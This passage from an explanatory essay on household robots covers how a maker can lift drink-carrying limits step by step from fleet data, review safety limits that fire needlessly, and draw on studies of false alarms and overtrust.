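A fleet can collect that evidence much faster. A thousand robots making two trips a day would complete 180,000 trips in 90 days. Robots that aren't allowed to carry hot drinks produce no data on spilling them, but the maker can start with cold drinks, since a robot spills cold water about as often as hot tea. If the fleet rarely spills water on anyone, the maker can allow warm drinks with a lid, then hot drinks with a lid, and perhaps later open mugs when only adults are at home.

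Before each step, the maker should write down what would justify it. For hot drinks with a lid, the conditions might be:

1. The robots have completed 180,000 trips with cold drinks in lidded mugs, without spilling enough on anyone for hot tea to have caused a burn needing emergency treatment.
2. At least 20,000 of those trips took place with a small child in the room, and the team has calculated a separate rate for them.
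3. The robot has passed staged tests with hot water and a dummy, including emergency stops.
4. The new limit applies to 1% of the fleet for a month before the rest get it.
5. A burn that needs treatment, or a doubling of near misses, restores the old limit at once.

Even meeting the second condition would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700 trips with a child present. If that isn't good enough, the maker should keep the ban near children and lift it for everyone else.

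Makers also need a reason to revisit limits that cause no accidents, because without regular review each injury leaves the robot a little more cautious. The maker can give every limit a review date and record how often it triggers, how often a person was at risk, and how often owners override it. If a limit triggers 1,000 times and reviewers find a real hazard in only two cases, the robot probably needs a narrower rule or a less disruptive response.

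### Errors, needless stops and trust

Owners adjust too, and may learn to ignore a robot that gives many false alarms. James Bliss and colleagues found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If only 4% of a robot's warnings are justified, as in the example of 1,000 household actions, its owner may soon dismiss nearly all of them.

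In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon and colleagues compared warning systems that missed problems with systems that gave false alarms. False alarms hurt people's overall performance more, and made them less willing both to act on a warning and to rely on the system when it was silent. Both experiments used computer tasks, so the effect might be weaker with a robot whose owner can see why it stopped. The results are still a reason to prefer precautions that need no attention, such as a lid, over questions and warnings.

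Mistakes lower people's opinion of a robot but don't necessarily make them careful around it. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues invited 40 people into a home with a robot that behaved either normally or faultily. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a pot plant. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues reported that all 26 participants in a simulated fire followed a guide robot, although it had just led half of them badly. A maker therefore can't assume that parents will keep a toddler away from a robot that has already made mistakes.

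In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Munjal Desai and colleagues had people rate their trust in a robot while working with it, and found that questionnaires at the end missed the trust people had lost through early failures. A maker should therefore ask owners about bumps and needless stops during the first weeks, and compare their answers with how often they use the robot, interrupt it or switch a safeguard off.
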